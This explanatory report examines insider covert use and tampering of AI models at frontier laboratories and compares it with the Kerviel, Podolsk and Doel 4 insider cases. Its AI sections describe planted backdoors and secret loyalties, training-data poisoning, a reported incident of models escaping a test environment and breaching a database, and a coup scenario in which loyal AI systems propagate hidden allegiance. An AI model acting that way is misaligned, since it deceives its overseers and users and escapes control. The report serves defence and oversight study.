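# Covert Insider Use and Tampering of AI Models Inside Frontier Laboratories

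## What an insider can do without taking the model

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems, such as an employee, contractor or executive. Insiders can abuse a model in two ways without stealing it. In covert use, an insider runs or retrains a model on the laboratory's own computers for a purpose the laboratory has not approved and does not know about. In tampering, an insider secretly changes the model, or the data, code or instructions behind it, so that other people use something different from what the laboratory thinks it has built.

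Security specialists have given more thought to theft than to tampering or covert use. Their field traditionally protects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay uncorrupted) and availability (systems keep running). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the research institute RAND has a framework for defending models against theft, but that there is no equivalent for integrity, the property that tampering attacks. Covert use fits these three categories even less well, because a model that an employee runs for her own purposes remains secret, uncorrupted and available to everyone else.

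How much evidence covert use or tampering leaves for an outsider to find depends on what the insider does and at what stage of the model's life. One claim is that neither leaves any. When a bank trader invents a deal, the other bank has no matching entry, and when a worker at a nuclear plant takes uranium, the plant holds less than its books say it should. A night's use of a model seems to leave no such discrepancy.

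### How a model is made, and who can change it

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what someone types. During training, software repeatedly shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a reviewer cannot read a model as a programmer reads code. Security tools may flag a malicious line in an ordinary program, but a behaviour introduced through training data becomes part of what the model has learned, as Banerjee and Aarne note, and leaves no obvious trace.

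The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. In the first, engineers and hired data workers collect huge numbers of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. The people who choose the sources and write the filters decide what the model learns from. Outsiders have some influence too, because anyone can put text on a public web page, but unlike members of the data team, they can't check whether their text passed the filters.

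The next stage is pre-training, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A team of engineers controls the training code, starts the run and monitors it. The run produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs further work before it can serve as an assistant. The engineers save checkpoints (copies of the weights at one moment) during the run and record how large the model's errors were at each. These records expose crude interference, such as adding noise to the weights, because the errors jump above the recorded curve. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker training a corrupted version separately and swapping it for the real one.

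In post-training, staff make the base model usable by training it further on smaller sets of examples, called fine-tuning, and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of work by many people. Most of the data is private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access, though outsiders can also tamper with it if the company trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data because they expect attackers to come from outside.

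Researchers also test what the model could do if misused, often using a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (July 2026). A tester may be able to run the least restricted version in existence even without permission to change the weights.

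Laboratories can start using a new model internally months before the public sees it. Staff have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. An insider who altered an internal model could therefore affect the next model through the code the altered model writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as an area where outsiders know especially little.

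To prepare a model for release, product engineers add filters that block certain inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An engineer who can edit the system prompt can change how a public product behaves without changing the model's weights. Updates continue after release, often through more fine-tuning, so the opportunities for tampering during post-training recur.

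### Running, retraining and altering

Someone who steals the weights can run the model anywhere, for as long as he likes, beyond the laboratory's monitoring. But he first has to move a very large file out of the company, which the company can watch for. An insider who leaves the weights where they are avoids that risk of detection.

One option is private running, in which an insider uses the model for her own purposes. For example, an engineer with permission to test an unreleased model might use it in the evenings to analyse company accounts, then trade shares on what it finds. Only a few pages of text, or what she can remember, would leave the building. Access controls would not stop her, because her access is genuine and they cannot check whether her purpose is legitimate. Unlike someone who had stolen the model, she would lose the use of it if the laboratory ended her employment.

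An insider can also fine-tune a model privately. Suppose a researcher takes a saved checkpoint and trains it on his own examples until it will write propaganda for a political movement, which the standard version declines to do. He files the job among his regular experiments. The original model is unchanged and no other user notices anything, but the laboratory now stores a model that only one person knows about. The job need not be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which in that case were generated by a stronger model. Private fine-tuning does leave more evidence than private running, since it creates a training job, a dataset and a new file of weights.

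An insider can also tamper with the shared model instead of stealing it. A member of the post-training team could, for instance, secretly add examples to a dataset so that the released assistant favours her brother's firm whenever a customer asks it to compare suppliers. She would need no further access, and the altered model would keep favouring the firm even if she resigned. However, customers could observe this evidence of tampering, though they might not recognise it as such.

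Existing definitions of an incident cover some of these acts but not others. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) includes both the unauthorised removal of a model's weights and their deliberate, malicious modification in one clause of its definition of a critical safety incident. The share-trading engineer has done neither, so that clause does not cover the engineer's conduct. It is also uncertain how American criminal law would apply. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when no foreign government is involved, but they know of no case that tests it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

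### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Some tampering just makes a model perform worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and consider it fairly easy to catch with ordinary performance tests. A model that performs well but has had something added to it is a harder problem.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or signs that the model is working on a certain organisation's code. Researchers have already planted simple backdoors through training data in experiments. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) proposes that a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, may be a state, a company or a single executive.

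Secret loyalties vary in what activates them, from a narrow cue to any conversation that offers an opening. They also vary in what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges would best serve the principal. The rigged supplier comparison is narrow in both respects, and it is also a backdoor, since the two terms overlap. A model with the broadest kind of loyalty would look for openings everywhere and choose its own means.

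Writers use the term "secret loyalties" for different ranges of behaviour, so they can disagree about whether such loyalties exist while meaning different things. Banerjee and Aarne keep the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for the broad end of the range, which remains a forecast because they judge that current models lack the awareness and independence for it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, produced narrow loyalties experimentally by fine-tuning openly available models to encourage users, under specific conditions, towards extreme acts in favour of one politician.

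### What inside access is worth

An outsider can rent a good model for a few dollars, but an insider can also use models the public may never see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was holding back an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model. Insiders can also use helpful-only versions, which have no guardrails. In July OpenAI announced that such versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. No insider directed the attack, according to Transformer's account, but it gives some idea of what a person with access to such models could ask them to do.

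The share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months. With that much computing power, an insider could run many copies of a model at once, and a private job would be a smaller part of the total.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, draws the most alarming conclusion from these advantages, that they could help the head of a laboratory seize power. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but that AI systems doing the same work could be built not to refuse. In their central scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey him and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until a later one controls military equipment. Along the way, he demands unmonitored use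 of the best model, citing productivity, and directs computing power to his own projects. The model helps him with strategy, persuasion and hacking before anyone else has anything comparable.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that all of this requires AI far more capable than that of 2025. They judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult at that time, because it took a large amount of technical work. The chance of being caught therefore depends largely on how many colleagues are around to notice, and if AI systems do the work, those colleagues are gone. Anthropic's 80% figure suggests that part of this change is under way, but it measures code written, not decisions taken or the number of people checking. How well detection will work is also uncertain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that it will improve too,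 but they worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit and too little access to its models and data.

Other researchers mainly suspect executives. Banerjee and Aarne agree that senior leaders are a special case, because leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. But Banerjee and Aarne add that junior researchers and engineers work directly with the training code, data and weights, and attract much less attention.

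### How many people have it

The fullest recent account of staff access is a Reuters story about OpenAI, which NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company described a "monorepo", a single repository that held most of its code. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have protected it, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Some research documentation was also on GitHub and Slack. Researchers often modified the sandboxes in which they stress-test new models, and those changes were not always checked for security problems. One engineer arrested by federal agents in October allegedly used an internal AI tool to search company documents.

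OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the monorepo does not contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. More than a year earlier, in July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* had described a system of "information tenting", under which only staff formally "read in" to a project could discuss it. Both accounts can be true if the company restricted access to its most secret projects and left the rest open. Broad reading rights would help a would-be tamperer learn how the data filters work, but would not on their own let them change the code or start a training run.

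Including contractors makes the group of insiders much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 while the bioweapon filters were off for that traffic. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them inadequately, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

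Laboratories have long known about the insider problem and have not always claimed to solve it. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promised robust controls against insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. It placed insiders who had that access, or could request it, outside the scope of the security standard in question. Anyone able to fine-tune a private copy or swap a checkpoint would fall into the excluded group. Anthropic has since replaced the policy. *Frontier model security*, another older Anthropic statement, recommended that nobody have standing access to critical systems and that staff ask a coworker for temporary access. The coworker would then know about the request, but not necessarily what the insider does afterwards.

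### External traces and internal logs

An external trace is a record or physical effect of an act that someone outside the insider's control holds or can observe. Some AI developers train on rented computers, and the rental firm has its own figures for how much they used. Customers can save their conversations with a model that someone has altered. But a supplier's bill may show that thousands of chips were busy on a given night without showing which of the jobs was private.

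A laboratory's own software writes its logs, and its own staff store them. The laboratory can also turn logging off, sometimes by accident. In the contractor case at Anthropic, a setting meant only for internal use disabled both the filters' blocking and the logging.

How independent a log is also depends on who the insider is. A log that the security team keeps on machines a junior engineer cannot reach is close to an external trace for her, but not for an executive who can give that team orders. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, partly to make sure that insiders have not manipulated training. Such records could reveal a good deal, but the company would still be the one keeping them.

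Reports to a government do not reliably reveal covert use or tampering either. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are private, and the law sets no minimum for what they must contain. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer. An insider cannot easily alter a report once the state has it, but an act the company did not know about will not appear in it.

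Banks, nuclear plants, intelligence agencies and technology firms have dealt with dishonest insiders for much longer than AI laboratories have, and their cases can help test whether covert use and tampering really leave so little trace. The questions for each case are what the insider did, what record the act left, who held that record, and what led to discovery. The last question is separate because the right people can hold a good record for years without having a reason to compare it with anything.

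## Bank reconciliation and the Société Générale trading loss of 2008

Banks can usually check a trader's account of a trade against the record kept by the firm on the other side, which would lose money if it got the details wrong. Even so, in January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet €49 billion on a rise in share prices. He had been hiding smaller bets since 2005, and his colleagues had raised dozens of alerts.

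### How a second set of books exposes a false trade

Banks use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two accounts. If a bank spends €1,000 on a computer, its accountant subtracts €1,000 from the cash account and adds €1,000 to the equipment account. A mistake in one entry leaves the books out of balance. This check is a weak defence against fraud because someone who invents a transaction can invent both entries.

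Banks therefore divide the work. Traders in the front office agree deals, and separate staff in the back office settle them by exchanging the money and securities. A middle office checks the traders' risks and results. Before settlement, the back office asks the other party to the trade (the counterparty) to confirm the terms. In reconciliation, staff compare two independently kept records of the same trades and explain every difference.

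Suppose a trader at Bank A buys 1,000 shares from Bank B at €50 each on Monday, and the price then falls to €45. He has lost €5,000. On Tuesday he hides the loss by recording a fake sale of the shares back to Bank B at €50.

| | Bank A's books | Bank B's books |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Bought 1,000 shares from B at €50 | Sold 1,000 shares to A at €50 |
| Tuesday | Sold 1,000 shares to B at €50 | No trade |
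| B owes A for Tuesday | €50,000 | Nothing |

In Bank A's records, the trader appears to hold no shares and to have lost nothing. But when the back office asks Bank B to confirm Tuesday's sale, Bank B can't find it. Bank B has good reason to check carefully, because accepting the trade would mean paying €50,000 for shares worth €45,000. The trader's best hope is to delete the entry before anyone contacts Bank B, then replace it with another.

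### Kerviel's bets and the entries that hid them

Kerviel became a junior trader in 2005. His job was to trade turbo warrants, products that let customers bet on a share or index with borrowed money, and to offset the risk the bank took on. From 2007 he could also trade competitors' warrants when their prices looked wrong. Neither task allowed him to hold bets on the market's direction for days or weeks. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for criminal cases, quoted the appeal judges' finding that his whole desk could carry at most €125 million of risk overnight. His managers did tolerate some smaller bets that he closed within the day.

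Société Générale's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), reconstructs Kerviel's unauthorized trading. In July 2005 he built up a position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. His manager found it and reprimanded him, but missed the false trades he had used to hide it. That manager left in January 2007 and was not directly replaced until April. By the end of March, Kerviel had bet more than €5 billion on a fall in the German share index, the DAX. His bets reached about €30 billion twice that year, and he ended it with a secret profit of €1.5 billion. He had to hide the profit too, since his real job could not have produced it.

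His usual method was to invent a trade that appeared to cancel out a real bet, so that his managers saw little net risk. The inspectors identified 947 such trades. He also invented matching purchases and sales at different prices to disguise profits and losses he had already made. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling them at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors counted 115 such transactions. They also found at least nine false provisions, accounting adjustments that lowered his apparent profit until staff checked them at the end of the month.

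Very few of these entries named an outside party with whom the back office could confirm the trade. Of the 947 invented trades, 743 had a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty's name, or nothing at all (the inspectors accepted that a few of the blanks might be honest mistakes). Another 202 named counterparties within Société Générale's own group, mostly a subsidiary called ClickOptions. Only two named an outside bank, Deutsche Bank. Société Générale did not seek confirmation of trades within the group, and it compared its positions with ClickOptions' only once a month. Kerviel also favoured trades with distant start dates, which banks confirm only a few days before they start. He cancelled the entries before anyone checked them, then replaced them with new ones.

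The separation between traders and back-office staff had weakened as well. The Commission bancaire, then France's banking supervisor, found that traders on Kerviel's desk could create, change and delete trades in the system, and that the assistants who were supposed to check them lacked independence in practice (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). One assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but left the question to the courts. According to the appeal judgment, Kerviel's assistant always maintained that he knew nothing of the unhedged bets.

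### Why 74 alerts did not stop him

The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10.

| What staff were checking | Alerts | Why they went no further |
|---|---:|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | They blamed recurring errors in recording trades and waited for the figures to return to normal |
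| Front-office results against the accounts | 13 | They accepted Kerviel's explanations, even improbable ones; managers who heard of the problem did not react |
| Trades missing a counterparty or broker | 10 | They followed procedure but did not verify his answers |
| Changes in account balances | 7 | They checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | They did not verify his answers or tell their managers |
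| Accounts of other companies in the group | 5 | They accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Back-office settlement and reconciliation | 4 | They cleared the discrepancies without asking for proof |
| Exposure to a single counterparty | 2 | They did not try to understand his explanation |
| Brokers' commissions | 1 | They checked only that the amounts matched the invoices |
| Capital required by regulators | 1 | They kept asking, which led to the discovery |

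In June 2007 accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between Société Générale's books and those of ClickOptions. The operations department attributed them to a counterparty error, and the accountants did not tell their superiors.

The staff mostly followed their procedures. Their task was to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel could clear one immediately by cancelling the trade that had caused it. He also spread his false entries across different types of trade, so he rarely dealt with the same people. The Commission bancaire noted that the bank had no system for detecting when a single trader was responsible for an unusual number of anomalies.

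When staff wanted documents, he forged them. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) listed seven false emails, including messages supposedly from Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan and BNP Paribas. The inspectors later searched the bank's email archive and found he had received none of them. He had not been able to add his forgeries to the archive, even though it was an internal record.

Kerviel's real bets left better evidence than his invented ones. He placed them on Eurex, a German exchange, largely through FIMAT, a brokerage owned by Société Générale. FIMAT required deposits against possible losses and listed the amount for each account in a daily statement. One account covered only the part of the bank's books that Kerviel used. His trading accounted for about a quarter of the bank's net deposit requirement at FIMAT's Frankfurt office from April 2007, and as much as 60% in early November. The middle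 office had these figures but looked only at the total it had to cover. The back office likewise paid daily gains and losses as one sum, which didn't show his separately.

Eurex wrote to the bank twice in November 2007, asking among other things about the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department relayed Kerviel's explanation to his manager, who did not pursue it. In December the department offered Eurex a conference call, but Eurex did not reply. Eurex had an independent record of Kerviel's trades on the exchange, but no unpaid debt to dispute, because those trades were genuine and the bank was covering them.

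Kerviel has always insisted that his superiors knew. They denied it, although according to a report described by Mediapart, their ignorance was hard to believe given the number of alerts in 2007. The appeal judges sided with the superiors. They accepted that his manager could have opened the database and seen every trade, but pointed out that managers worked from summaries of risk and profit, which the false entries were designed to distort. His new manager had received two hours of training on the database and admitted he did not know how to use it.

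### The phone call to Deutsche Bank

At the end of 2007, eight of the trades hiding Kerviel's profit named ClickOptions as the counterparty. On 2 January 2008 he asked a colleague to change the name to Baader, a small outside broker. Société Générale had no collateral agreement with Baader, so neither firm would expect the other to hand over cash or securities as the trades gained or lost value. That made Baader a convenient name to use, but the lack of collateral also made the trades look very risky.

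Risk staff noticed the exposure on 7 January and suspected an error. The next day, Kerviel gave a colleague an explanation that she later admitted she had not understood. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department closed the matter on 10 January. But on 8 January the back office had sent a copy of its data to the accountants who calculated how much capital regulators required the bank to hold, and his cancellation did not change that copy.

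On 15 January those accountants found that the eight trades had produced a startlingly high figure. A colleague in front-office support told them that Kerviel had cancelled the trades. They asked Kerviel how he had re-recorded them, could not understand his reply and took the matter to a manager. When Kerviel learned at a meeting on 17 January that the missing collateral agreement was the problem, he claimed that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank and produced a forged email as proof. On the evening of 18 January his managers decided to phone Deutsche Bank the next day, and the call showed that the trades were fictitious.

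By 20 January the bank had uncovered the €49 billion bet. It lost €6.4 billion selling it off over the next three days, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the trader's 2007 profit. He had hidden his activity for about two and a half years and had been making very large bets for about one. The call came four days after the accountants' first questions.

A court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison in 2010, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full loss. The Cour de cassation later upheld his conviction but overturned the damages because the lower court had ignored the bank's own contribution to the loss (Le Club des juristes, 2016). In 2016 another appeal court reduced the sum to €1 million and called the bank's controls "woefully inadequate" (Business Recorder, *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank*, 2016). The Commission bancaire had already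 fined Société Générale €4 million.

### What mandatory leave can reveal

Many banks make staff in sensitive jobs take a block of leave every year, often two consecutive weeks, during which they cannot use the bank's systems. A colleague takes over their work and answers any queries about it. This is meant to expose frauds that need constant attention, such as Kerviel's cycle of cancelling and replacing trades.

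Société Générale had a leave procedure, but the Commission bancaire found that Kerviel's managers did not enforce it. The head of the Delta One division, which included Kerviel's desk, formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times but accepted his father's death as an explanation. Two weeks' absence might not have exposed every false trade, because some had start dates about a month away, but someone with no reason to lie would have had to answer the questions about missing counterparties in his place.

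An AI laboratory could use the same rule against an insider who has to keep a private job running or repeatedly explain away its costs. The rule would do little against a tampered dataset, because the insider has nothing more to do once the laboratory has trained a model on it.

### Which acts in a laboratory have a counterparty

Kerviel got away with his trades for so long that his case is an imperfect example of the value of reconciliation, but the evidence needed to stop him existed. FIMAT's statements showed the deposits on his real bets, and Deutsche Bank could have confirmed at any time whether it had agreed to a trade. Société Générale could have fixed its failure if its staff had been more curious and had called sooner. Such diligence helps much less when no outside party has a record that staff can check.

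Outside companies also keep records of some of a laboratory's work. A cloud provider, for example, records how much computing the laboratory uses. An error in the bill would cost one of them money, so both have reason to check it. Any dispute would be about the amount, however, and the provider is paid whether or not a job was approved. A bill broken down by project or user would be more useful than a single total, if someone compared it with the list of approved work.

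A company that supplies training data may keep a copy of what it delivered. If an insider later changes some of the examples, comparing the laboratory's copy with the supplier's would reveal the changes. It would also reveal added examples, but only if the laboratory could account for every other source in the final dataset. The supplier has little reason to suggest the comparison, because the laboratory has already paid. There may be no outside copy of data that the laboratory's own staff wrote or generated.

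Customers have an interest in honest answers, but even those who save their conversations have no record of how the model should have answered. Bank B knows that it did not buy the shares, but a customer whose assistant recommends a supplier can't easily tell whether the advice is biased or just bad. If the hidden behaviour has a narrow trigger, most customers will never encounter it.

Other acts have no counterparty. When an employee puts a private question to an internal model on the laboratory's own machines, fine-tunes a private copy there, or alters a dataset that her colleagues made, no other firm has delivered anything or expects payment. The laboratory may have logs, and Kerviel's case suggests that such internal records can matter, since the accountants' copy of his trades started the inquiry that caught him. But he kept offering explanations for that copy until his managers called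 Deutsche Bank, and a laboratory investigating a suspicious query would have no equivalent outside party to call.

An insider may still involve an outsider when she acts on a model's output. If an engineer uses an unreleased model to choose shares, for instance, her queries have no counterparty, but her trades do, and her broker has a record of what she bought and when. That record could help a regulator investigate suspicious trading, though it would not show that a model had advised her.

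## Nuclear material accounting and the Podolsk theft of 1992

A nuclear plant can discover a theft without asking any other firm, because staff can measure the remaining uranium and compare it with the books. However, this comparison can miss small, repeated thefts. In 1992 an engineer in the Russian town of Podolsk took about 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little at a time, and his plant's accounts never showed a loss.

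### The material balance and its error

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary sets out the calculation at the centre of this work, the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Shipments here include waste and any other recorded loss. At a site that handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and staff should investigate anything else. A plant that handles powders and liquids can't expect zero, because some material sticks to pipes and ducts and every weighing or chemical analysis is slightly off. The standard values for measurement error, which date from the 1970s, range from 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant to 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel.

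Suppose such a plutonium plant starts the year with 200 kg, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and measures 242 kg at the end. It should have 250 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for. But an error of 1% on 1,000 kg is 10 kg, and the alarm is usually set at two or three times the error. If it is set at 30 kg, a discrepancy of 8 kg is far too small to trigger it.

Eight kilograms of plutonium is also the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For uranium, the figure depends on the enrichment level, which is the share of the isotope uranium-235. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) and 75 kg in uranium below 20%.

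A real loss of 8 kg will occasionally trigger the alarm, if the measurement errors happen to add to it. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chances in this example are:

| Amount actually missing | Chance of an alarm set at 20 kg | Chance of an alarm set at 30 kg |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 kg | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 kg | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| 30 kg | 84% | 50% |
| 50 kg | 99.9% | 98% |

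Lowering the alarm threshold catches more plutonium thefts but also gives staff more false alarms to investigate. Adding up several years' balances helps, because random errors partly cancel while thefts accumulate, but it is slow. If each year's error were independent, a thief taking 8 kg a year would take 120 kg over 15 years before the expected total passed three times the combined error. Errors that repeat every year, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, do not cancel.

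A thief who doesn't falsify the records relies on measurement error to hide the loss. One who does might list emptied containers as full. Inspectors look for this by opening and measuring a random sample. The IAEA's formula for how many containers to check is N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the total number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to empty, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all the emptied ones. With 100 containers of 2 kg each, a thief would have to empty four to steal 8 kg, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four must check 44. Taking a little from every container would leave more containers short, but each shortfall would be harder to measure.

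Material accounting works only if inspectors can reach the material. The IAEA (2026) said it had warned Iran's government in January that it would not be able to rule out diversion without declarations about the affected sites and access to verify them.

### How Leonid Smirnov stayed within the permitted loss

Leonid Smirnov was a long-serving engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a state research institute that worked on experimental reactors. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, describe his job as weighing highly enriched uranium, accounting for it and dispensing it to research teams. Because he did the accounting, Smirnov produced the figures that should have shown that the uranium he stole was missing.

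Smirnov explained his motives in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the first name in the title is wrong). Prices in Russia had begun rising much faster than his salary, and he had read in a newspaper about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium. He wanted a new refrigerator and a gas stove. He thought he might get $500 for the uranium he stole, about two years' pay, but he had no buyer and planned to find one by walking around the offices of Moscow firms.

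Luch accepted that some uranium would be lost in spills and drains, and let the laboratory write off around 3% as "irretrievable losses". Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than that, and kept part of the difference, about 1% a month. The uranium he stored on his balcony was recorded as lost. Between May and September 1992 he took roughly 50 to 70 grams at a time while colleagues were out of the room. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times over three and a half months. Investigators later weighed the stolen uranium and found 1,538 grams.

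If his 1% figure is right, he was handling about 44 kg a month, and Luch would have written off as much as 1.3 kg of it each month without investigating. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* instead describes the whole theft as 1% of the facility's material. The two figures imply very different amounts of uranium at Luch, but both are well under the 3% limit.

The theft was also small by the IAEA's standard. At 90% enrichment, the 1,538 grams stolen contained at most 1.4 kg of uranium-235, less than 6% of a significant quantity. The standard is meant to catch governments that want a bomb, and Camp suggests that plants worried about thieves should set much lower limits. Despite the small amount, Potter and Sokova (2002) count Podolsk as the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of weapons.

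A better check was possible because the drains at Luch led through a purification system to storage, where someone could have measured how much uranium arrived. They would probably have found less than the laboratory had written off, and the difference would have been the amount stolen. But Mytsykov (1995), an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, reported in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* that even in 1994 one store at Luch measured enriched uranium only at the end of the entire process and kept the finished product in unmarked containers. Luch was not unusual. At Mayak, another Russian nuclear plant, normal losses ranged from 0.08% to 0.85%, a difference of 7.7 kg on one tonne of material.

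Luch had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched his bag. Workers had counters for checking their own hands, but could choose whether to use them. Camp thinks that requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the uranium, together with better physical security, would have helped to catch the theft or prevented it.

Police arrested Smirnov at Podolsk railway station. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* gives the date as 9 October 1992. He had packed the uranium in lead and was waiting for a train to Moscow, where he meant to leave it in a luggage locker. By his account, he stopped to greet some drunken neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from a factory, and the police took them all in. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* states instead that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing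 equipment from Luch. In neither version were the police looking for uranium. Smirnov told them what was in the containers because he was afraid they would open them. A court gave him three years' probation.

Smirnov told Frontline that the authorities did not know what to do with the recovered uranium, because the books already balanced without it and they couldn't add it to the totals.

Mytsykov described two other Russian thefts that show the importance of taking inventory. A storekeeper at Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons centre, stole 5.5 kg of uranium-238, along with platinum, titanium and 49.5 kg of tantalum. Investigators could not establish a shortage from the records because the store had never carried out an inventory. At Arzamas-16, another such centre, police found 5.1 kg of uranium-238 on an unemployed man. Laboratory analysis traced it to the local research institute, but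 the institute had no record of its removal, and the investigation never established who had taken it.

### Doel 4, where nothing went missing

Counting stock doesn't help when an insider damages something instead of taking it. On 5 August 2014, somebody tampered with the system for emptying lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in northern Belgium. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, about 65,000 litres of oil ran out in 37 minutes. Alarms sounded, but the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that staff could not stop the turbine in time and its shaft seized. A material balance would have been the same before and after, because this all happened in the non-nuclear part of the plant.

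The plant shut down automatically. Inspectors found the valve undamaged (World Nuclear News, *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*, 2014), which made an ordinary breakdown less likely. Belgium's nuclear regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention" (quoted in Modern Power Systems, 2014).

Repair estimates started at €30 million and rose above €100 million. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) added that Electrabel, the operator, could lose €40 million a month in income. According to Electrabel's *Doel 4*, the reactor restarted on 19 December after 600 people had worked on it, so the lost income alone could have reached about €180 million.

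Prosecutors were sure that an insider had sabotaged the reactor. In a statement quoted in The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*, they said the person must have been an employee or subcontractor of Electrabel's parent company, with access to the technical zone. They never identified the person. Investigators had evidence of glued locks and closed pumps, and one witness described a white man in dark clothing and glasses or safety goggles. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reported that the investigating magistrate eventually closed the case without charging anyone.

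The Doel 4 case resembles sabotage of a model, which shows in the model's performance. It is less like a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular input triggers it. The case also suggests that discovering tampering may do little to identify the culprit when many people have access and nobody has recorded their actions.

### Seals, cameras and cotton cloths

A government could leave its declared stock intact while secretly enriching uranium at a site that inspectors have never seen, or using a declared plant for an undeclared purpose. IAEA inspectors therefore also look for signs of such activity.

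IAEA inspectors put seals on containers and equipment. Some are simple wire loops with a unique number and markings. Others run a fibre-optic cable through the lid and record electronically whenever someone opens it. Cameras cover the long periods when no inspector is present. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. A broken seal helps inspectors decide where to look, but it does not prove theft, since someone may have snapped it by accident. To find out whether material is missing, they measure the quantity inside.

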